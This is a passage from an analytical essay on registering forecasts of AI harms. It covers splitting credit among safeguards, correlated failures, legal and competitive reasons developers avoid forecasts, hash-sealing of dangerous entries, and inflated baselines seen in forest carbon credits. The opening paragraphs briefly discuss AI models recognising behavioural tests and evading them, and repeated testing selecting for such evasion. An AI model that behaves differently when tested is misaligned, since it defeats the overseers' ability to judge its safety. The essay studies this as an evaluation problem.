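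These measures could still fail. Hubinger expects that models will eventually recognise even tests built from real work, because records of past work differ from new tasks. Repeated testing can also select for a model that evades the tests, according to Anthropic's essay. If a developer trained 20 dangerous models and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. An entry should therefore state how many times the developer changed the training and tried again.

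Researchers could also deliberately build a dangerous model and see whether it passes the tests. If it passes, the tests are inadequate. Catching it would be only indirect evidence that other models that pass are safe, because a model can be dangerous in many other ways. Someone who gives great weight to the possibility of hidden misalignment can therefore reasonably assign all behavioural tests likelihood ratios close to 1, but should do so whichever side the results favour.

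### Dividing credit among safeguards

The credits assigned separately to overlapping safeguards need not add up to the total, as with the riflemen in the firing squad. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they attribute disease to several risk factors. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of heart disease caused by a combination of smoking, inactivity and poor diet, which analysts count under all three. According to *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, the shares of worldwide oesophageal cancer deaths attributed to five risk factors add up to 115.8%.

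In the near-miss example, the developer's classifier stopped 75% of 40 serious attempts, and refusal training stopped 60% of the rest. We ignore the account bans and assume that refusal training would also stop 60% of attempts if there were no classifier. Together the two safeguards stop 36 attempts, and there are at least five ways to divide the credit between them.

| Rule | Classifier | Refusal training | Total |
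|---|---|---|---|
| Count only attempts that the other safeguard would have missed | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Count everything each could have stopped alone | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Credit the classifier first | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Credit refusal training first | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Divide in proportion to what each could have stopped alone | 20 | 16 | 36 |

Global health researchers combine these rules. *Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)* describes a model that estimates how many deaths health programmes prevent. The model credits preventive measures first, then credits treatments only with averting deaths that the preventive measures did not. When several preventive measures act on the same cause of death, it divides the credit among them in proportion to how far each one expanded and how well it works.

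A registry should adopt a fixed rule in advance so that people can't choose whichever rule makes them look best. But no experiment can show that prevention deserves to come first, and it would be more honest to leave the overlap undivided. In the example, 12 attempts depended on the classifier, six depended on refusal training, and either safeguard could have stopped the other 18. The cancer study similarly assigns about 42% of deaths to the five risk factors acting separately, 33% to combinations of them and 25% to other causes.

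Reviewers could check the figures of 12, six and 18 by running the same requests with each safeguard alone. This gets harder with more safeguards, because ten safeguards have 1,024 possible combinations. Safeguards run by different organisations, such as AI companies' filters and DNA sellers' checks on orders, are also hard to test together.

Overlap can also lead people to overestimate the total protection. If six safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets past all six. But their failures are unlikely to be independent, because an attack that fools one safeguard is probably a difficult one, and so more likely to fool the others. Littlewood and Strigini similarly describe how programs written by separate teams to do the same job tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Suppose each safeguard misses 5% of ordinary attacks and 55%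 of difficult ones, and one attack in ten is difficult. Each still misses 10% on average, but about one attack in 360 now gets past all six.

### Harms nobody registered

A registry covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. Nobody can earn credit for safety work that happens to prevent an unforeseen harm, and no entry will be scored as wrong if such a harm occurs. Scores could therefore make developers look better informed than they are.

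One partial remedy is to add a general entry, where developers register the chance of a serious incident in the next year that fits none of the specific entries. Reviewers could also count how many incidents fitted a specific entry. If eight out of ten did, the registry would seem to cover most of the common dangers. A low proportion would be a reason to discount a good record on the specific entries.

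This works only for harms that happen often enough to count. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Their earlier record would have given little warning of it. Similarly, an unprecedented AI catastrophe could follow years in which every incident matched a registered prediction.

Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging how far a development method's past successes can support the next product. If the method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is

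(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

After ten generations of AI models without an unforeseen catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 92% chance that the next generation will avoid one too. The remaining 8% is a large risk for a catastrophe. The rule also assumes that the next generation resembles the previous ten, which Leike and Hubinger doubt for models that become more capable than the people overseeing them.

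## Why would developers and researchers avoid making these predictions?

A developer that registers a frightening prediction about what would happen without mitigations takes on legal and commercial risks straight away, and may never get credit for it. Researchers outside companies have less money at stake, but they can still be wrong in public. Both groups are usually safer saying nothing, or something vague.

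### Prevention earns little credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil. The title quotes an engineer at a car company. Most of the companies rewarded people who rescued troubled projects at the last minute more than people who prevented such crises. The rescuers rose to senior jobs, where they were likely to favour people like themselves.

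Managers also misjudged what had caused an improvement. In Repenning and Sterman's example, managers press workers for the equivalent of six more productive hours a week. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The managers see six extra hours of output and attribute all of it to the pressure they applied, overstating the effect of that pressure threefold. The damage from the lost training comes much later, when nobody connects it with the decision.

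Registering a prediction could help people who prevent problems claim credit, but they would have to admit to a problem early, and the engineers in these companies avoided doing that. At one firm, their motto was never to reveal a problem until they had the solution. At another, they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects and hoped that someone else's would be discovered first. An AI safety team facing a release date might keep quiet about problems with its model for the same reason.

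Voters seem to undervalue prevention too. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US counties' votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in those counties over the three years before each election. It adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for national trends. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

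They also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million:

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 for each dollar spent

The total rises to about $15 if we also count later cycles, assuming 4% annual interest and projects that lose 6% of their value a year. This is an average, and the next dollar might achieve less if the government has already paid for the most urgent projects.

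Healy and Malhotra consider one possible explanation for why voters don't reward disaster preparation, which is that they cannot see what a disaster would have done without it. A no-mitigation prediction would supply that comparison. But they also found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Shared relief, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes, although people could see it. So a good forecast may not be enough to make prevention popular, especially as people receive no direct payment when a classifier works.

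Other research is more encouraging. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study in which people opposed preparedness spending mainly because they were poorly informed about its advantages. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators underestimate public support for such spending. Even so, the most useful readers of an AI registry are probably insurers, funders and regulators, who have a professional reason to care whether a safeguard works.

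### Forecasts as evidence in court

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. Courts can consider how much a precaution would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

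The developer in the invented example registered an 18% chance of an outage without its classifier and 4% with it. If an outage costs $2 million, the classifier is worth

(0.18 − 0.04) × $2,000,000 = $280,000

Suppose the classifier costs $50,000 to run and the developer switches it off in May to save money. A business that suffers an outage in June can use the developer's forecast to argue that the precaution was worth more than five times its cost. If the classifier stays on but fails, the business can still argue that the developer knew how dangerous the model was.

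Juries may punish a company for having studied a risk. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a car accident. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the risk. These damages are meant to punish and deter, and they come on top of any compensation for the victim. If the company had put a higher value on safety in its calculations, participants used that figure as a starting point and awarded more.

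Viscusi connects this with real verdicts. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after people were burned in a Chevrolet, partly because the company had analysed the risk of fire and the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan. The company had considered improving the minivan's rear latch, at 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds Viscusi's result unsurprising given the public anger at Ford, which had rejected an $11 safety change to each Pinto after a similar calculation.

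These companies had all considered a safety measure and decided against it. A developer that predicts that removing a classifier would cause harm, and keeps it running, faces less legal risk. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer rejects a measure or later drops it. Unfortunately, reviewers could also score predictions most directly in these cases, because they can observe what happens without the measure.

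Kierans and colleagues argue that good records can reduce liability, because a company can use them to show that it took care. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation could reduce nuclear operators' liability and make insurance easier to get. They add that AI companies have already publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks. A company that acknowledges such risks, commits to a safety standard and then ignores that standard may face a negligence claim even if it never publishes a forecast.

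Their argument is convincing for a company that acts on its own forecasts, but weaker for one that made a defensible decision to accept a risk, because Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies even when their analyses were sound. The legal professionals' opinions are also less direct evidence than verdicts would be. Judges may be fairer than juries, since Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about damages and risk.

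The U.S. Congress dealt with a similar fear in 1998, when it found that worries about liability were stopping companies from sharing information about Y2K. The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* let a company label a written statement as a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". In most private lawsuits, opponents could not use that statement against the company to prove that what it said was true. Courts could lift the protection in cases of fraud or bad faith, and it did not apply when public authorities brought an enforcement action.

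A law for AI forecasts could work the same way. An injured business could still sue using the developer's logs and other evidence, but could not use the registered 18% to prove its case. This would remove a deterrent to registering forecasts but would not add an incentive. After the Y2K law passed, companies still had little incentive to report the failures that occurred, as the Senate Special Committee noted in 2000.

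A registered prediction could also expose a developer to claims from investors. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers about important risks. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advises investors to check Anthropic's prospectus for safety incidents, testing and monitoring, and for any sign that stronger safeguards could delay products. If a developer registered a high chance of serious misuse but called the same risk remote in its prospectus, investors who lost money could argue that it had misled them.

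Staying out of the registry would not remove this danger. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that a prospectus that plays down a risk may also conflict with the public statements of the company's safety researchers. The simplest protection is for the company to use the same figures in the registry and the prospectus and explain which safeguards each figure assumes. The Y2K law left companies fully responsible for their securities filings, and a law for AI forecasts probably should too.

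### Rivals who stay quiet

A developer that publishes an alarming forecast may lose customers to a rival that has an equally dangerous model but publishes no forecast. In a hypothetical example, two developers would each gain $3 million if both published, because customers and insurers would trust them more. If only one published, it would lose $10 million of business to the other.

| | The rival publishes | The rival stays quiet |
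|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes | Gains $3 million | Loses $10 million |
| The developer stays quiet | Gains $10 million | No change |

A developer does better by not publishing predictions, whether or not its rival publishes. The rival is in the same position, so neither publishes, although both would gain if they both did.

A registry could solve this by keeping each forecast confidential until both developers have registered, then publishing the two together. If the rival never registers, the forecast stays private and the developer loses nothing. Companies might worry that this breaks antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Y2K law also addressed that concern by temporarily exempting agreements made solely to fix Y2K failures or share information about them, but not agreements to fix prices or boycott anyone.

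Joint publication works only if the developers expect to benefit from it. If the forecasts would frighten customers away from AI altogether, both companies would prefer silence. The competitive disadvantage of publishing is hard to judge. Kierans and colleagues accept that secrecy may give some firms a short-term advantage, but they don't estimate its size. A few developers might welcome an alarming forecast as publicity for a powerful model, which would tempt them to exaggerate.

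### The risk of a recorded mistake

A forecaster can look wrong even with accurate probabilities. If someone gives each of 20 unrelated harms a 10% chance, and those are the true risks, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them happens. Critics can then quote the 10% forecast for that harm as a failure. Someone who only warned that "serious misuse is possible" avoids this criticism, because no result could contradict the warning.

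Publishing average scores over many forecasts would help, and so would showing how other people did on the same questions. Funders could also give more weight to a researcher with a mediocre record than to one who has never made a checkable prediction.

Researchers who leave their counterfactuals vague can also use them to justify almost anything. *What just happened?*, a post by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, criticises alignment researchers for helping to speed up AI. Some of them argued that faster progress now would use up the easy improvements and make later progress slower and safer. The post's objection is that defenders of this argument can always imagine a world that would have been worse. A researcher who believed the argument could have registered predictions of how quickly investment would grow if AI companies pushed ahead and if they held back. The first prediction would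 have been easy to check.

The post is one participant's account, and some of the people it criticises disagree. Paul Christiano, who worked on training language models with human feedback, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without that method. Against him, the post cites an OpenAI result in which people preferred answers from a small model trained with feedback to answers from a model over 100 times larger trained without it. This is evidence that the method made models more useful, but it doesn't show how long a rival would have taken to release something equally popular.

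Researchers may also fear offending powerful companies. *What just happened?* admits that its author voted down a critical post out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. A registry could let researchers build a public record under a pseudonym. Pseudonyms would protect employees less well, because a forecast based on unpublished tests would reveal that it came from inside the company.

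Sceptics have even less reason to make these predictions. If nothing terrible happens, many people will assume the sceptics were right, whether or not they predicted anything specific. A sceptic who registers a prediction of fewer than 10 serious attempts and a 1% chance of an outage without the classifier only gives reviewers a way to find a mistake.

But a sceptic who stays vague also gives up the chance to earn real credit. In the previous section's example, the probability that alignment was easy rose from 56% to 85% when the dangerous behaviour never appeared. A sceptic who had predicted that result could claim much more credit than one who had only waited for nothing bad to happen. A registry could invite critics to answer each developer's entry using the same definitions and dates.

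### Sealing dangerous details

Some entries would help attackers. If a developer publishes that its model breaks into 60 of 200 practice systems with the classifier off, attackers learn that the classifier is worth defeating. Describing which attacks worked would help them even more.

The developer can seal the entry using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. With a common method called SHA-256, the fingerprint is 64 characters long whatever the length of the text. Changing a single comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. The procedure has three steps:

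1. The developer writes the entry, adds a long string of random characters, and calculates the hash of the whole text.
2. The registry publishes the hash and the date, while the developer keeps the text secret.
3. On an agreed date the developer publishes the text, including the random characters, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that it matches.

The random characters prevent outsiders from guessing the sealed text. If that text were just a whole-number percentage, an outsider could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

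A hash shows that the text hasn't changed, but the author might have sealed other texts too. A developer that wanted to look good on eight yes-or-no questions could seal 256 entries, one for every possible combination of answers, then reveal only the correct one. Someone who sealed a single set of random guesses would have a 1 in 256 chance of a perfect score.

To prevent this, the registry should publish how many entries each developer has sealed on each question. Readers who saw that a developer had sealed 256 entries would not be impressed that one was perfect. The registry should also require the developer to open every entry by the agreed date, and give any that stay closed the worst possible score. If the developer opened all 256, with each answer stated as certain, its average Brier score would be 0.5, twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

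The count works only if the registry can identify who is filing, since a developer could otherwise spread its entries across many accounts. The count also has to allow for honest changes of mind. A developer with new test results could file a revised forecast, marked as replacing the old one, and reviewers would score both.

Some details may be too dangerous to publish even years later. The developer could deposit the full text of those in a secure register run by a national AI safety institute. Congress set a useful precedent in the Y2K law, which let federal agencies collect information in confidence. The agencies could not pass it to third parties without permission, and nobody could use it in a civil lawsuit. Without similar protection, a court might order an AI developer to produce its sealed entry. Thieves might also target the register, so the institute should hold only the details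 that reviewers need.

### What a compulsory register would change

A rule requiring every developer to register predictions would help most with competitive pressure. In the example with two rivals, a penalty of more than $10 million for not publishing would make publishing the better choice whatever the other company did. Developers not covered by the law could still withhold their predictions and take customers from those that complied.

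The rule would also make recorded mistakes less embarrassing, because every developer would have some. It would give developers less protection against lawsuits. Jurors could hardly blame a company for writing a forecast the law required, but lawyers could still quote the forecast unless the law also restricted its use in court. Dangerous details would still need to be sealed. Independent researchers and sceptical commentators could still avoid making specific forecasts unless the rule covered them too, and forcing private critics to make them would be hard to justify.

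Developers might also file predictions without doing any real forecasting. Repenning and Sterman describe a company that spent millions on a new product development process, with compulsory project-management software and formal reviews. The engineers still had to meet their old deadlines and had no time to learn the new tools, so they worked around the process while appearing to follow it. AI staff who had to file a forecast in the week before a release might similarly copy the entry for the last model and change the version number. A registration deadline well before release would give them more time, and reviewers could reject entries that did not reflect the new model's tests.

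## Would those who make the predictions exaggerate the danger they claim to prevent?

Fear of lawsuits and lost customers may stop some AI developers from registering a frightening prediction, but those who do register one could gain by making it more frightening. If an author gets credit for the harm that a measure prevented, the obvious calculation is

credit = predicted harm without the measure − observed harm

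Suppose a safeguard cuts the number of outages in a year from 12 to 10. A developer that predicted 12 outages without the safeguard gets credit for preventing two. If it had predicted 22, it would get credit for preventing 12. The second forecast is less than twice the first, but the credit is six times as large, because credit is only the amount by which the forecast exceeds the 10 outages that occur. Reviewers can count those 10, but they can't observe how many would occur without the safeguard unless a lottery sometimes switches it off.

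A developer can exaggerate the danger without lying. If four defensible methods give forecasts of 11, 12, 15 and 22 outages, the developer can choose 22 and justify every step. And if many developers make honest but inaccurate forecasts, those whose forecasts happen to be too high will appear to have the best safeguards.

### Forest carbon credits

The strongest evidence comes from carbon markets, which pay people for harm they claim to prevent. A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air or removed from it, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Many credits come from projects that protect tropical forests, known as REDD+ projects. The project's operator forecasts how much forest people would clear without the project (the baseline) and sells credits for the difference between the baseline and the actual loss. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues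 (2025) write in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* that "the more 'catastrophic' the baseline, the more credits a project can claim."

Operators have usually set the baseline by choosing a reference area, measuring how fast it lost forest over the previous decade or so, and projecting that rate forward. The baseline then stays fixed for up to ten years.

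Researchers can check a project's baseline afterwards by looking at similar forests that had no project. West, Börner and colleagues, in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), did this for 12 projects using a method called synthetic control. For each project, they found the weighted mix of properties in a Brazilian rural land register (for example, 60% of one and 40% of another) that best matched its accessibility, terrain and past deforestation. They then used forest loss in that mix after the project began to estimate how much forest would have been lost without the project.

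Only four of the 12 projects consistently lost less forest than their comparison areas. The researchers repeated the calculation for places with no project to see how large a gap could arise by chance. Only one project had a gap larger than that.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) later studied six other countries, which had no similar land register, in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*. For each project, they instead placed 1,000 circles the size of the project at random across the country, kept those whose surroundings had been losing forest at a similar rate, and built the weighted mix from them. According to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*, the published version found evidence of reduced deforestation in only eight of 26 projects. Eighteen projects had published enough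 information to calculate credits. Their operators had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which about 5.4 million, or 6.1%, matched real reductions.

That figure is probably too low, because in the preprint West and colleagues counted any project without a statistically significant reduction as having achieved nothing, even though some of those projects may have had a modest effect.

### Objections to the carbon studies

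Verra, the organisation that certified these projects, called both studies "patently unreliable". It mainly objected that the researchers had matched areas on physical features such as slope and distance from towns, and ignored local farming and the local economy. They might have compared threatened forests with forests that nobody wanted to clear. Verra also pointed out that it issues credits only after a project has delivered results, but those results are measured against a baseline set in advance, so an inflated baseline still produces too many credits.

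Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) criticized the six-country study in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. One author belonged to a Verra advisory group, but the paper's examples are easy to check. A project in the Democratic Republic of Congo protects dense rainforest, yet savanna dominates three of its four comparison areas. The project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, but none of the comparison areas was in one.

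They also re-ran the analysis without one of its filters, and the result reversed for seven project areas. For one Colombian project, the estimate changed from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its comparison areas to 2,500 hectares more. When they applied two stricter tests of whether the comparison areas had tracked the project areas before the projects began, 24 of 30 failed.

Their other main objection was about satellite data. Suppose the satellites detect a share *d* of real deforestation and wrongly report a share *f* of intact forest as cleared. If both shares are the same inside and outside the project,

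measured difference = true difference × (*d* − *f*)

Mitchard and colleagues used 0.19 for *d* and 0.08 for *f* for a drier part of Africa. A project there that saved 100 hectares would appear to have saved 11, compared with about 83 in wet tropical forest, where the data are much better.

These problems are serious when judging a single project, but they weaken the overall conclusion less. Mitchard and colleagues found two errors in how the study converted hectares into credits. In one, the study compared its result with the number of credits operators expected instead of the smaller number they received. Correcting both errors raises the 6.1% only to 9.8%.

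Thales West, the study's lead author, later joined Swinfield, Williams and colleagues in testing some of the objections. Their 2026 paper, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. It found that global satellite maps showed more deforestation inside the projects than the operators had reported, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. This is a good answer to the claim that global maps generally miss deforestation. It only partly answers Mitchard's group, because the comparison used a different map from the one they criticised and could not cover the operators' reference areas.

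Verra's *Response to New West et al. Study in Science Magazine* (2023) had also objected that the study examined only 24 of 93 registered projects. The combined analysis covers 44 projects, 45% of those producing credits by 2020. Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* describes another study that reached a similar result.

| Source of the estimate | Share of claimed credit that was real |
|---|---|
| The six-country study, as published | 6.1% |
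| The same study with the corrections from Mitchard and colleagues | 9.8% |
| Six evaluations combined by Swinfield and colleagues | About 9% |
| The study that Eos describes | 13.2% |

The estimates cover some of the same projects and don't all define the claimed credit in the same way. In their 2025 article, West and colleagues accept that results can depend on the choice of method and that no single method is definitive. But the errors would have to be very large and all in the same direction for most of the credits to have been real.

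### Bad luck or bad faith?

Some baselines were probably too high for innocent reasons. Brazil's policies after 2004 sharply reduced deforestation, so even an honest forecast based on earlier years would have been too high. The six countries in the later study had no comparable fall in deforestation. West and colleagues suggest three possible causes there: poor forecasting, baselines that stayed fixed while conditions changed, and deliberate inflation to sell more credits.

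Across the 17 projects that supplied maps, Swinfield and colleagues found that reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects themselves. For one project in Peru, the average travel time was 13.8 hours in the reference area and 25.5 hours in the project, and forest cover was 78% and 95% respectively. Loggers and farmers usually clear accessible forest first, so the choice of reference areas favoured a high baseline. The maps can't show whether an operator chose an area for profit or because nothing better was nearby.

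Not every operator inflated the baseline. Three projects avoided more deforestation than they claimed, and 36 of the 44 appear to have slowed it. Likewise, if an AI developer exaggerated its forecast, its safeguard would deserve less credit but might still have reduced the danger.

### Utah's preschool bond

Investors in a Utah preschool programme benefited from a similar calculation. Goldman Sachs and others paid for preschool places through a social impact bond, in which investors fund a public service and get their money back if it meets agreed targets. Before the children started preschool, the programme used a vocabulary test to predict which of them would need special education. The investors received a payment for each child identified this way who did not end up needing it, which was nearly all of them.

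Critics doubted the baseline because it treated every child with a very low score as a future special education pupil. A child can do badly on an English vocabulary test because the family speaks another language at home. Suppose 100 children score very low, 10 would need special education without preschool, and two still need it after preschool. The programme has helped eight children avoid special education, but the investors are paid for 98. Following similar children who did not attend preschool would have given a much better baseline.

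An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted every request its classifier blocked as an attack prevented. In the invented near-miss example, the classifier blocked 30 serious attempts. If each had a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, blocking them prevented about 0.15 outages.

### Who gains from a wrong forecast about AI?

A developer can claim a larger benefit from its safeguards by forecasting high harm without them and low harm with them. The high forecast also makes its model look powerful, and the low one makes the company look responsible, but only the low forecast is easy to check.

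Safety organisations have a similar incentive because they need to raise money. Suppose one tells donors that its work reduced the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If the risk without its work was really 9.1%, it has overstated its effect tenfold, although its forecast was off by less than one percentage point. Sceptics can gain from errors in the other direction. A company that opposes regulation benefits from a forecast that AI would be harmless without it, and a commentator may have built a reputation on making that claim.

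But a forecast that turns out too high doesn't prove that the forecaster was self-interested. Before the Active Site laboratory trial, superforecasters with no obvious stake in the result also expected AI to help novices much more than it did. And some people who work on AI safety, including Hubinger and Dalrymple, have published lower estimates of the danger.

Critics use "safety-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", for safety claims that improve a company's image without making its products much safer. They may accuse a company of relabelling ordinary product work as protection against disaster, or of exaggerating a danger to advertise its model. Some accused OpenAI of such exaggeration in 2019, when it said GPT-2 was too risky to release in full.

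A company can believe in a danger and still exaggerate it by publishing the highest of several estimates. The usual defense is that a company that only wanted publicity would not accept large costs. OpenAI gave up a planned release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and people who earn nothing from AI companies give similar warnings. This is a fairly good argument that the warnings are sincere, but a weaker one that they are not exaggerated. A delay may also cost a company less than it seems if customers would have rejected an unreliable product anyway.

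A registry could make safety-washing easier. A developer might advertise that it had "registered a 60% risk and reduced it to 4%", and many readers would assume that someone had checked the 60%.

### What would keep the forecasts honest?

Someone who earns nothing from the baseline could set it. According to Third World Network, Verra moved partly toward this in November 2023, when it published a method that puts Verra itself in charge of setting baselines. Under such a rule, the operator in Peru could not have chosen its own reference area. But Verra still depends on a market for credits, and West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, suggest using independent analysts.

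In Brazil, even an independent forecaster would have missed the effect of the new policies if they had extended the old trend. For AI, a national safety institute could write the no-mitigation forecast, but it would need the developer's unpublished tests. It would also have to guard against its own bias, since its budget may grow with the perceived danger.

Sceptics could enter rival forecasts on the same question. A critic checking the Peruvian baseline for faults would probably have noticed the difference in travel times and proposed a lower baseline. The registry should publish both forecasts without averaging them. If the true risk is 18%, the developer says 60% and the sceptic says 1%, the average is about 30%, and either side can move it further by making its forecast more extreme. The registry would do better to score both sides on a point where they disagree, such as whether there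 will be 40 serious attempts or fewer than 10.

Checkable indicators would have exposed some weak carbon forecasts before anyone sold a credit. West and colleagues cite an examination of nine projects whose models tried to reproduce past deforestation. The best was 11.7% accurate and three were below 1%, so a minimum accuracy of even 20% would have excluded all nine.

In an AI prediction, an author could forecast every indicator honestly and exaggerate only the last step. If the developer's entry put each attempt's chance of success without the classifier at 2% instead of 0.5%, the forecast would rise from 18% to 55% without any change in the test results. Reviewers should give little credit for a final figure that depends on an unsupported guess at that step.

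Penalties are harder to design. A certifier could have cancelled credits when later comparisons showed too little benefit, but the penalty for the Colombian project would have depended on whether the analyst applied one particular filter. It would be fairer to penalize a project only when several methods agree. Swinfield and colleagues found statistically significant overclaiming in 32 of the 42 projects for which they could calculate a margin of error, so a cautious rule could still have penalized most of them.

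The penalty also has to account for undetected exaggerations. If a developer gains $100,000 from an inflated forecast and reviewers detect one in ten such forecasts, the penalty must exceed $1 million for exaggerating to lose money on average. The rule should penalise underprediction as well as overprediction, because otherwise it would encourage developers to understate danger, which could be the worse mistake.

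Finally, the registry could allow changes to a baseline only under a rule fixed beforehand. If Brazilian baselines had followed forest loss in named comparison areas each year, they would have fallen as the government's policies took effect and risen in 2019, when deforestation increased sharply. Operators would have known less about their future income, which could have made projects harder to finance. West and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately damage the comparison forests to make a project look better.

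AI baselines can go out of date in the same way. If every rival adopts a classifier during the forecast period, last year's keyword filter is no longer a realistic alternative, and a rule could require reviewers to use the typical rival's safeguard instead. But if the rivals were copying the first developer, that developer would lose credit it deserved. The developer should say at the start whether it expects rivals to copy its classifier, and how reviewers could tell if they did.
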